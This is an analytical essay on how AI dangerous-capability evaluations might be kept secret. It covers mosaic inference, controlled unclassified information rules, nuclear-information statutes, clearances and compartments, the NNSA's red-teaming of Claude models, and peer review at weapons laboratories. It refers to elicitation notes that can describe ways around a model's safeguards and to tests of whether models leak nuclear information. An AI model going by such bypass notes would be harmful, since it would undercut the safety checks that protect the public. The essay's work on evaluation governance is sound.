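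AI also offers a partial answer to Pozen, because it makes mosaic claims easier to test. *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*, an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, discusses "Operation Mosaic," an exercise that FBI director William Webster described in 1982. Webster explained how harmless-looking records released under FOIA could expose sensitive sources when someone combined them with later releases or personal knowledge. An agency or company can now give a capable model the material it plans to release, along with public sources, and see whether the model reaches the conclusion it fears. If it does, a judge or reviewer has something definite to examine. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the release is safe, since an adversary may have private information or a better model next year.

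### Finding the smallest removal

A company can take the useful part of both doctrines and leave the vagueness behind by working through three steps before it publishes.

1. Name the feared inference in one sentence. Here it is that topic C matters most to the testers and is also where this model helps most. "Someone might learn something" is not specific enough.
2. List the pieces that support it, including substitutes. In the example these are the topic names, the number of questions, the difficulty ratings and the model's scores. The human experts' score on each topic belongs on the list too, because a low score reveals that a topic is hard even if the ratings are missing.
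3. Find the smallest removal that breaks the inference, and then try to rebuild it from what remains.

A 1978 case that Quist describes, *Halperin v. National Security Council*, comes close to the third step. The council had refused to release a list of policy study titles in date order, because linking the titles to their dates would show foreign analysts what worried the president. The judge upheld the refusal but left the requester free to ask for any list of the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence and edited form.

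In the sample evaluation, the least the company would need to remove is probably the topic names. It could publish every number in the table with the letters A to J in place of the names, and outsiders could still see whether the model had scored 60% or 100% on the hardest large topic. They could not judge whether the company had chosen the right topics, so a few trusted reviewers would need to see the names. The company also could not publish the random sample of 30 questions, because a reader could sort them by subject, count them, and start matching subjects to letters.

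Before release, the company could ask several testers to identify C using the lettered table, the ten names in random order, a capable model and everything the company had already published. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten. If the testers did clearly better, the company would have to remove the question counts as well.

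## Controlled unclassified information as a middle tier

The topic names in that example are too sensitive to publish, but few officials would classify them. The federal government protects a great deal of similar information, including personal records, police files and companies' trade secrets, as controlled unclassified information (CUI).

Agencies used to invent their own labels for sensitive unclassified information. A 2009 report found more than 100, many without a clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. Steven Aftergood of Secrecy News gives "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only" as examples. An official who received another agency's document could not rely on its label to know how to handle it. In November 2010, President Obama issued *Executive Order 13556*, which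 ordered agencies to adopt an "open and uniform program." The National Archives runs the program through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which also oversees classification. The detailed rule, 32 CFR Part 2002, followed in 2016.

### How the rule works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), unclassified information can become CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses it. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or specifically permit agencies to protect it. Neither an official's belief that a document is dangerous nor an agency head's general authority to run the agency is enough to make it CUI.

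ISOO keeps a public online registry of approved categories and the legal basis for each, and agencies may use only those categories. Most laws that protect information don't explain how to handle it, so the rule supplies a default set of controls called CUI Basic. If a law sets handling requirements, the information is CUI Specified and those requirements apply, while the default controls cover anything the law leaves out. Specified controls can be stricter than the default controls or just different from them.

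Whoever designates a document as CUI must name the responsible agency and mark every page that contains CUI. Marking individual paragraphs is encouraged but optional. If there is too much material to mark item by item, a notice on a login screen is enough, which would suit a server full of transcripts. Information that qualifies is still CUI even if someone forgets to mark it.

Nobody needs a clearance to see CUI. Agencies should share it when that furthers a "lawful Government purpose," which can include the work of outside bodies such as local police. They can restrict who sees it only with a limit approved in the CUI registry, and someone who still has significant doubt about whether a limit is appropriate after checking the agency's policy must leave it off.

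Agencies should lift the control as soon as practicable. Where feasible, they must name in advance the date or event that will end it, and every authorized holder must be able to check whether the event has happened. A leak does not end the control. An agency cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request on the grounds that the material is CUI, and must apply the Act's exemptions to the content itself. Authorized holders can challenge a designation, including anonymously, and take the dispute to ISOO.

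### What a contractor's computers must do

When outsiders keep CUI on their own systems, agencies generally have to hold them to SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Defense contractors follow its second revision, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups. They have to limit who can log in and what each user can do, require more than a password for sensitive access, keep activity logs, encrypt CUI, control entry to equipment rooms, wipe old drives and prepare for security breaches.

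The requirements apply to every system that handles CUI. In an AI evaluation, that would include the servers running the model, because the model has to process the questions. A company would probably set up a separate cluster for the test rather than bring all its computing systems up to the standard. The standard also covers systems rather than people, so it does not specify which biologist should see which answer.

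### Two nuclear rules that reach further

The CUI rule binds outsiders only by agreement. Congress had already gone further for two kinds of unclassified nuclear information when it added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980 and section 148 in 1981.

Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act created Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), which the Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information and E.O. 13556* lists among the department's sensitive but unclassified markings. UCNI covers certain details of defense nuclear facilities, their security, and declassified weapon designs. The department's regulation, 10 CFR Part 1017, limits UCNI to government information. In practice, the regulation mainly binds the department, its contractors and others it gives access to, although the statute allows penalties against anyone who violates the regulation.

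Section 147 covers Safeguards Information, which includes the detailed security plans of nuclear power plants. Private operators write these plans, which include the number of guards and the location of alarms, but the law still requires the operators to protect them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules in 10 CFR Part 73 bind anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information. Access generally requires a background check and a need to know.

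The penalties are much the same under both sections. The Act allowed civil fines of up to $100,000 per violation, and the agencies have since raised the limit for inflation. A willful violation is punishable by up to two years in prison, or 20 if the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Both sections also require the agency to impose only the minimum restrictions needed and to find that disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of specific harms such as theft or sabotage.

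Safeguards Information is the closer precedent for AI testing because it covers documents that a company wrote about its own property. It also avoids the notice problem of Restricted Data, because an operator knows when it is writing a security plan. However, unlike AI developers, reactor operators need a federal license, so the Commission knows who they are and can inspect them.

### The sample evaluation inside and outside the government

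As long as the company in the sample evaluation works alone, none of its material is CUI, because none of it came from an agency or was made for one.

If the company sends its file to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, under a voluntary agreement, CAISI's copy can become CUI, but the company's original does not. A CAISI employee who passed the answer key to a friend would be misusing CUI, but the CUI rule would not stop the company from posting the same key on its website.

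Suppose CAISI sends the company 50 questions of its own, marked as CUI. The agreement should require the company to follow the CUI rule and report any failure to do so. If CAISI shares the questions without an agreement, it can only "strongly encourage" the company to protect them. The controls still apply when someone quotes or paraphrases the information in a new document, so a transcript that repeats one of the questions would be CUI too. The model's total score repeats none of the questions, so it would not become CUI for that reason. It is less clear whether a safety filter trained on the transcripts would be CUI, since the rule covers "incorporating" information but its drafters were thinking of documents.

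A contract would have the broadest effect. If CAISI paid the company to run the whole test, the company would create the questions, answers, transcripts and report for the government, and any of them could be CUI.

Evaluation materials would still need a category in the controlled unclassified information registry, and there does not appear to be one for AI evaluations. The export-controlled information category would fit reference answers and correct transcripts about producing listed pathogens. The company's elicitation notes and private questions could qualify as proprietary business information when CAISI holds them. But that category protects the company's commercial interests, so it would offer no reason to keep the notes secret if the company no longer cared whether they were released. If a cyber test uncovered a new flaw in a government network, a category for weaknesses in information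 systems might cover it.

CAISI's own 50 questions are the hardest to categorize. They aren't the company's property, and questions without answers are unlikely to be export-controlled. But a middle tier should protect government tests that developers have not seen. Commerce could probably solve this by issuing a regulation that protects such tests and asking ISOO to approve a category based on it.

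CUI status alone would not exclude the three foreign evaluators, although export rules would still apply to some of the answers. A limit on sharing could exclude more people. If CAISI marked its questions "Federal Employees and Contractors Only," a company with a voluntary agreement but no contract might not be allowed to read them, and a university biologist asked to check them might not be either.

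### Uneven marking and high costs

After reviewing four oversight projects, the DoD Office of Inspector General found in *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) that parts of the Defense Department may have restricted documents unintentionally, by choosing "Federal Employees and Contractors Only" or "Federal Employees Only" as a default when no limit was needed. The department's own checks found that 11% of more than 26,000 documents from 2024 lacked the required block showing who had designated them, up from 9% the year before. At the 2024 rate, about 37 of the sample evaluation's 340 questions and tasks would lack this block.

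Inside Defense reported that a 2023 audit found the department did not "effectively oversee" the officials who mark documents as CUI. In 2026 contractors were still complaining about "inconsistent" marking, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) describes requests for standard guidance on common types of data.

Many civilian agencies have not finished setting up their CUI programs. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) uses self-reported figures from 82 departments and agencies. By September 2024, nearly four years after the deadline for completing a CUI policy, half had completed one, and 41% had finished securing their information systems. A White House review that began in 2022 slowed the work because many agencies waited for new rules that never came.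 The Department of Commerce had completed its policy, but the Department of Health and Human Services, an obvious partner for biology tests, had not. Neither had the National Archives, which runs the government-wide program.

Cost has been the main complaint from small firms. The Defense Department, now also called the War Department, planned to require outside certification of contractors' security from November 10, 2026, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. In July it suspended that requirement. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses in a War Department statement. The underlying NIST requirements still apply, but contractors mostly assess themselves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term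 reforms.

Suspending certification makes the work cheaper but leaves the government with weaker evidence that contractors are secure. Some independent AI testers are small organizations that would struggle to afford the certification or the 110 requirements behind it. An agency that required both might be left with fewer testers, mostly large defense contractors.

### The proposed contract rule

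Civilian agencies such as Commerce still have no standard contract clause for CUI. Federal procurement regulators proposed one in January 2025 and issued a revised version on June 23, 2026. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that the revised version would require contractors to meet the newer third revision of the NIST standard and to report unauthorized disclosures within 72 hours of discovering them, up from eight hours in the earlier draft. Comments closed on July 23, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

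The proposal would help with the marking problem. Before awarding a contract, the agency would fill in a form identifying the CUI the contractor should expect to handle. CAISI could list its 50 questions and any transcript that repeats them, but it could not list in advance which of the model's answers would contain a working production method. A contractor that found such an answer would have 72 hours to tell the agency that it looked like unmarked CUI, and would have to protect it until the agency decided. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology in higher education, asked regulators to give objective signs for recognizing unmarked CUI. Biology evaluators would need the same help, because a wrong answer from a model can look much like a right one.

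The proposal would also let evaluators work on ordinary laptops if the laptops only displayed a remote desktop and no CUI left the secure system. The company would then not have to secure 12 laptops to the full standard. But the clause would cover procurement contracts, so a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI would still depend on the terms the two sides wrote into it.

### Which evaluation material belongs in this tier

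Assuming that a registry category applied, CUI would suit some of the sample evaluation much better than the rest.

| Material | Suitable for CUI? | When control could end |
|---|---|---|
| Headline scores and general thresholds | No, publish them | Not applicable |
| Private questions | Yes | When the testers retire the test |
| Scores by topic and the detailed report | Yes, while reviewers examine them | On a set date, subject to review |
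| Elicitation notes | Yes | When the company fixes the weakness or withdraws the model |
| Raw transcripts | Mostly, after someone removes the worst passages | With the elicitation notes, unless an answer is still dangerous |
| Reference answers and expert corrections | Only the less dangerous ones | Often no natural date |

Elicitation notes fit this tier best. Defenders outside the government need them, and a company can announce that it has withdrawn a model, so everyone who holds the notes can check whether this has happened. Until the model is withdrawn, the notes may need stronger protection if they describe an easy way around the safeguards of a widely used model.

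The most dangerous reference answers need more than the default controls. CUI Basic starts from a "moderate" rating for the harm a leak could cause, which in the federal rating system means serious harm. A correct answer that could help someone start an epidemic should be rated "high", which means severe or catastrophic harm. An agency can require stronger controls from a company only if the company signs an agreement accepting them.

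Congress could close that gap with a law modeled on Safeguards Information, and elicitation notes would again be the easiest material to cover. Like a reactor's security plan, they describe the weaknesses of one company's product, and the company knows it is writing them. A reference answer describes biology, which other people can discover independently, so a law covering it would need a much narrower definition to avoid the problems of a born-secret rule.

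## Clearances, need-to-know and compartments for evaluation teams

If an agency classified the most dangerous reference answers instead of marking them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), every evaluator who handled them would need a clearance. The clearance process starts with the evaluator's employer.

### How an evaluator gets a clearance

A company must have its own facility clearance before its staff can see classified information, and it needs a sponsor to get one. The eCFR (the online federal code) section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the sponsor to be a government agency or an already cleared contractor, and the company to need access for a contract or agreement. The company must be organized and located in the United States and free of excessive foreign control. Its senior manager and two security officials must also hold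 clearances. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets most contractors, returns 67% of applications as incomplete and publishes no processing time.

The company can then ask the government to vet individual employees, in three stages.

1. Initiation: the employee fills in a long questionnaire about her life, and the company checks that it is complete.
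2. Investigation: investigators check records and, where necessary, interview people.
3. Adjudication: officials weigh the findings against published guidelines and decide whether to trust her.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, gives the latest average times for defense contractors' staff, in days:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
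| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

The government's targets are 40 and 75 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The newer averages cover all cases, while older published figures left out the slowest tenth, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the process has slowed down. The older figures were also unreliable. According to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, congressional auditors found errors in 36 of 42 statistics they sampled from one quarter of fiscal year 2024, although agencies say they have since fixed the calculation. Intelligence agencies take longer, an estimated 9 to 12 months according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, and sometimes require a polygraph test.

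The government can shorten the wait by granting temporary eligibility for up to a year while it finishes the investigation, but a temporary Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data. An employer can also recruit someone who already holds a clearance. Accepting an existing clearance takes about two days within the Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

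Vetting continues after a person receives a clearance. In June 2026 DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations and now relies on continuous record checks, which alert security staff to possible problems. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts have kept employees from moving to new programs. At the Department of Homeland Security, reviewing an alert took 13 days on average, and 92% of alerts were low-risk. An evaluation team could therefore lose a grader for about two weeks of a short test because of a low-risk alert.

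### Why a company can't clear its own staff

A company can run background checks on its employees, but only the government can decide who may see classified information. Under the eCFR rules for contractor employees, the company must confirm that a person needs access for a classified contract. It must also keep clearance requests to the minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees."

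That restriction suits AI evaluation poorly, because nobody knows in advance which sessions will produce a dangerous answer. The company in the sample evaluation has no classified contract, so it can't clear its 12 evaluators as a precaution. Even if an agency sponsored the company today, a new Top Secret clearance would take about eight months, on top of the time for the facility clearance.

The three foreign evaluators would find it harder to get access. In rare cases the government grants a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" if she has unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence, and she can see only what the government may release to her country. The British evaluator's knowledge of virology might qualify her to read a Secret reference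 answer, but not a Top Secret one.

### Compartments inside a clearance level

Even a clearance and a need to know are not always enough, because some information has a further access list of its own.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is one such category. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), a directive from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, defines it as classified intelligence that concerns or comes from intelligence sources, methods or analysis and requires formal access controls. People may discuss or store it only in approved facilities. A report on what a terrorist group has tried to make might qualify, though a textbook fact about a pathogen would not. Question writers would want to read such a report to test for realistic threats.

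A special access program is a compartment that officials can create for other subjects. The Obama administration's classification order allows one when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is "exceptional" and the normal rules for its level are not enough. The program must ordinarily involve a reasonably small number of people, and the department must review it every year. Only the heads of State, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and national intelligence, or their principal deputies, may create one without the President's authorization. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, isn't included, so CAISI could not have a compartment for AI tests unless the President authorized it or one of those officials created it.

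The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets. A Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while the lower L clearance gives access only up to Confidential. The department's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data*, an order approved in August 2026, adds subject-based compartments called Sigmas, three of which remain active. In FAS's *Sigma Category Definitions*, Sigma 14 covers weapons' vulnerability to unauthorized use, Sigma 15 the systems that control their use, and Sigma 20 certain improvised nuclear devices. A person with a Q clearance still needs separate permission for each Sigma.

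The department has been reducing the number of Sigmas. It dropped ten in 2011 and an eleventh, Sigma 18, in the August order. Sigma 18 included complete designs of some weapon components, but these are still Restricted Data, so readers still need a clearance and a reason to see them. An AI agency could likewise reserve compartments for a few kinds of material instead of creating one for every topic on a test.

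### What compartments did for the Manhattan Project

General Groves based security for the wartime bomb project on compartments, in which people were to learn only what their own jobs required. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where most of the tens of thousands of workers learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The compartments also limited what some spies could steal. David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union rough sketches of the parts he worked on, which were much less useful than the information it got from physicists.

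This secrecy slowed the work. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the project by about 18 months because people in different compartments could not combine related facts. Szilard had feuded with Groves throughout the war, so his estimate may be high. The Navy was developing another method of enriching uranium and exchanged little information with the Army project. Groves ordered a plant using the Navy's method only in mid-1944, after J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that it could supply partly enriched uranium to the other plants. Secrecy was only partly to blame for that delay, because Groves had known about the Navy's work since 1942.

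Richard Feynman gave a clearer example in a 1975 lecture about his time as a physicist at Los Alamos. The Army had assigned technically trained recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project, they improved the methods themselves and finished nine problems in three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Practice and better procedures must account for some of this, but the recruits could hardly have improved a calculation without knowing its purpose.

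Feynman also described a serious danger at Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist visiting the plant, saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Army officials knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never hold that much in one place, but they did not know that a chain reaction can start with much less when the uranium is in water. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the risk. Oppenheimer told him to insist that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless people there understood the physics. The officers agreed within minutes, and engineers redesigned the plant to keep the material apart.

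The story comes from one man's memory three decades later, but the problem he described is general. The workers at Oak Ridge could not have asked Los Alamos for the missing fact because they didn't know anything was missing.

Compartments also failed to stop spies whose jobs gave them broad access. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists there talk fairly freely across groups, which helped them solve hard problems but also gave spies more to report. At Oak Ridge, the Soviet agent George Koval monitored radiation, a safety job that required him to cross compartments and took him through many buildings.

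### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has been testing Anthropic's models with the company since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November, reports that the NNSA first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. NNSA staff ran the tests, but the public accounts do not identify everyone who could see the questions or results. Anyone who saw classified material from the tests would have needed the right clearance and a need to know. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

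According to Anthropic, after a year of tests the NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, and the company used it to build a filter. Anthropic, for its part, could not freely share its users' conversations with the government. It said that working within both sides' restrictions was harder than the technical work.

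This arrangement let the NNSA test the model without revealing nuclear secrets to Anthropic's staff. But a test divided this way can miss a dangerous ability. If a cleared physicist gets a vague reply to a hard question, she may conclude that the model can't answer it. An engineer who had worked on the model might see that it needed a different prompt, more time or a tool, but he can't read the exchange. If he tries his own questions in an unclassified setting, he can't grade the answers. Elicitation can raise a model's performance so much that the physicist could underestimate the danger by a wide margin.

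The division also makes repairs harder. Engineers can use a general warning to decide which conversations to block, but they may still not know why the model gave a dangerous answer or whether a fix worked on the original question. Delay makes this worse because models can be replaced quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two months after the NNSA started testing its predecessor.

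Clearing a few of the company's engineers would help most, but they would then know things they couldn't share with their colleagues, just as the magazine's lawyers in the Progressive case couldn't share what they learned with their clients. An easier remedy is a rehearsal, in which engineers watch the cleared testers question the model on a harmless subject of similar difficulty and correct the testers' technique. This would catch generally poor prompting, but not a problem that appeared only on the real questions.

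### Cleared staff and access tiers at AI companies

Some companies now have employees with security clearances. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to provide models to the national laboratories, it said that cleared researchers would advise on safety. Its February 2026 agreement with the Department of War also provides for cleared engineers and safety researchers. These employees work on government projects, and their clearances don't entitle them to see every classified test of an OpenAI model.

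Companies have also built their own compartments, which need no government approval. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting" for sensitive projects. While it was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Anthropic's stricter security standard, in force since May 2025, requires a second person to approve access to model weights. These measures mainly protect products, algorithms and weights, but a company could also use them to protect reference answers and transcripts. An employee who broke the rules would risk dismissal and a lawsuit, but would not ordinarily be prosecuted for disclosing classified information.

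### The sample evaluation in four compartments

The company in the sample evaluation could divide its 12 evaluators into four groups of three.

| Group | Must see | Can work without |
|---|---|---|
| Question writers | Threat scenarios, questions, reference answers | The model, transcripts, scores |
| Model operators | Questions, the model, elicitation notes, transcripts | Reference answers, grades |
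| Graders | Questions, reference answers, the model's final answers | Elicitation notes, full transcripts |
| Report authors | Scores, thresholds, a description of the test conditions | Individual questions and answers |

This would cut the number of people with the answer key from 12 to six, and the number with the elicitation notes from 12 to three. The biology would still be partly exposed, because the operators' transcripts contain about 186 correct answers, although the operators don't know which ones are correct.

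The division would also hide errors. Suppose the operators set a length limit that cuts off 15 of the model's answers before they reach a conclusion, and the graders mark them wrong. The graders don't know that the limit caused the unfinished answers, and the operators never see the grades. If the model would have answered all 15 correctly, the limit lowered its score from 67% to 62%.

Another error could make the model look too capable. The writers may have adapted 30 questions from a published exam, and the operators may know that the model trained on that exam, but neither group knows both facts. If the model answered all 30 correctly from memory, it got 156 of the other 270 right, or about 58%. Its lead over the experts on those 270 would be about three percentage points instead of seven, assuming the experts did equally well on both sets.

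A mistake in the answer key could also go unnoticed. The operators might notice that the model gives the same answer to a question ten times in a row, and the graders would know that the key gives a different one. Anyone who knew both facts would have reason to check the key. The report authors see only totals, so they wouldn't see any of these errors.

The company could let one of the report authors follow a random sample of 30 questions from first draft to final grade, with access to everything about them. The sample would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 15 cut-off answers, and would include about three of the 30 exam questions. This person would see only a tenth of the answer key, but would also need the elicitation notes, so four people would have those instead of three. This small increase in exposure would give the company a good chance of finding errors that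 the compartments hide. The company should vet this person with particular care, because a spy would most want a job with access to every compartment.

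## Peer review inside secret weapons laboratories

An employee who follows a sample of questions from first draft to final grade can catch some of a divided team's mistakes, but she works for the company and may share its blind spots. Scientists normally deal with this problem by publishing their work so that strangers can criticize it. Nuclear weapons designers can't publish their designs, and since 1992 American designers have not been able to set off a weapon to see whether it works. The United States relies instead on a second group of people who know the same secrets but did not do the work.

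### Two laboratories for one job

Much of the public account of this system comes from *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies study that Congress ordered. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government set up a second design laboratory in Livermore, California, to compete with it, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore deliberately tried different designs, and its first few failed their tests. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts.

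Until 1992, weapons designers could settle disagreements with a nuclear test, and the United States carried out 1,032 of them. Designers now rely on computer simulations, smaller experiments and reviews of each other's work. The National Academies estimate that each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them internal. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so when their results are similar, both teams trust the answer more. When the results differ, the teams look for the reason. One such comparison resolved long-standing differences over plutonium and reduced the uncertainty in the simulations.

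In 2008 the two laboratory directors and the NNSA started the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Each director chooses questions about their own laboratory's weapons, and a team at the other laboratory answers them with its own models. The team reports directly to the director who asked, and no funding depends on the result. The process was still running in 2020, when Livermore assessed the B61, W76, W78 and W88, according to the *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020).

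These assessments feed into reports that the law requires every year. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires the head of each laboratory and the commander of Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, to assess every weapon type they are responsible for. Each laboratory head must also appoint a "red team," with members from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments, but they must send the President every report "without change," and the President must forward them to Congress. The red teams, however, report to the laboratory head, who need only pass on a "concise summary" of their findings and could soften a criticism before anyone in Washington read it.

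Reviewers also need to see the evidence. The U.S. Code has called for each laboratory to have "full and complete access to all weapons data" so that peer review can be rigorous. This right is unusually broad for a system that otherwise relies on compartmentalizing information.

### What the 2015 study found

The study committee's members held clearances and questioned managers and staff at all three laboratories, in classified sessions where necessary. They found peer review generally "healthy and robust". In their clearest example of its value, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. The error was in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

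That example supports one of the committee's main warnings, that insiders can be too close to a technology to notice its subtle weaknesses. The National Academies found that Sandia should use more outside experts, as its own new guidance required. For most of their reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold them, whom to invite or what to do about the findings. Some observers also feared that the two laboratories were becoming too similar to check each other, because staff moved between them and the government encouraged them to share codes.

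The committee was more worried about the lack of design competition. The laboratories had not held a full competition since 1992, and the number of scientists with hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon was expected to reach zero in "the next decade or so," which is about now. The committee recommended regular competitions, perhaps every five years, in which teams would build a prototype that would not enter the stockpile. It expected critics to object that this could encourage an arms race.

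A recent competition had also shown that review can go badly when the reviewers want to win. In the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by Defense Department and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the experience left "deep-seated negative feelings" at the two laboratories. Congress canceled the program before anyone had built a prototype. The committee wanted competing scientists to criticize each other's work privately first, and to have time to respond before the customer saw it.

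The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because without nuclear tests a mistake that every reviewer missed might never be discovered, and because the committee had relied on the laboratories to choose the speakers. It also found few cases in which review had forced a major change. It thought designers mostly got things right and often caught their own mistakes while preparing for review. If so, part of the benefit comes from designers knowing that a competent outsider will check their work.

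### Reputation without publication

Weapons scientists present papers at classified meetings such as the Nuclear Explosives Code Development Conference and write for classified journals such as *Defense Research Review*. But few people can read these papers, so a scientist's standing depends heavily on what colleagues have seen her do.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s, compared nuclear tests to initiation rituals in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). A designer had to defend her ideas to skeptical senior colleagues and predict what the device would do, and the test then showed everyone whether she was right. Laura McNamara's 2001 dissertation on Los Alamos, *Ways of Knowing about Weapons*, describes how designers learned their trade through apprenticeship and testing, and how hard it was to pass on their judgment once testing had stopped.

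Their work suggests that a closed community can build trust without publication as long as something outside it, such as a weapons test, can prove its members wrong. Without tests, a senior scientist's reputation may rest on predictions that nobody can check anymore.

### Outside experts and aging plutonium

The government also asks for advice from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, many of whom hold clearances. The National Academies class JASON's members as outside experts rather than peers, because they might not be able to do the work they review.

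JASON's best-known weapons review concerns plutonium pits, the cores of a nuclear weapon's first stage. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, so a pit might eventually stop working properly. Its expected lifetime determines how soon the country needs new pits. According to the Arms Control Association, the previous estimate was 45 to 60 years, and in 2006 a joint study by Los Alamos and Livermore raised it to at least 85. JASON, which Congress had asked to check the science, judged the laboratories' method valid and concluded that most types of pit would last more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun measures to address the problem.

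The estimate changed mainly because of the laboratories' own research. JASON confirmed a surprising result that outsiders might otherwise have distrusted. The laboratories' figure of 85 years was a minimum for pits in general, while JASON's 100 years applied only to most types, so JASON was not simply correcting the laboratories. But when Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much aging mattered, an outsider with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a way of studying the problem that both adopted.

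JASON has since returned to the question of how plutonium pits age. NNSA's *Pit Aging*, a letter that accompanied the group's 2019 report, enclosed written responses from both laboratories, so readers could compare the criticism with the reply. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) notes that scientists began to observe some aging effects after 2010, but concludes that the plutonium is "aging slowly" and that present weapons performance is not in question. It also warns that some statistical analyses of old test data are risky and need rigorous external review. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* notes that the finding of slow aging may complicate NNSA's case for giving priority to large-scale pit production, which Congress has set at 80 pits a year.

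### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore was trying to build a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The National Academies cite the case as a success for review between laboratories, because Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible. But the correction came only after enthusiasts had briefed senior officials.

In December 1983 Teller wrote to the President's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the government's chief arms negotiator that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who managed the program, drafted letters correcting both claims. The congressional auditors' review *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (GAO, 1988) found that Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not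 send them, and Woodruff didn't. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the head of the CIA using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

Part of the problem was that the reflectors used to measure the laser could glow when the bomb heated them, so a detector might record that glow as laser light. A Livermore scientist had warned about this soon after Teller's first letter, and in August 1984 Los Alamos ran its own test, measured the effect differently, and found little or no sign of a laser. Livermore corrected its results only in the summer of 1985, and JASON reviewed the program that September. Thirty members of Congress then asked the Defense Secretary to postpone the next test, which would cost $30 million, until the measurements were fixed (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*), but the program went ahead.

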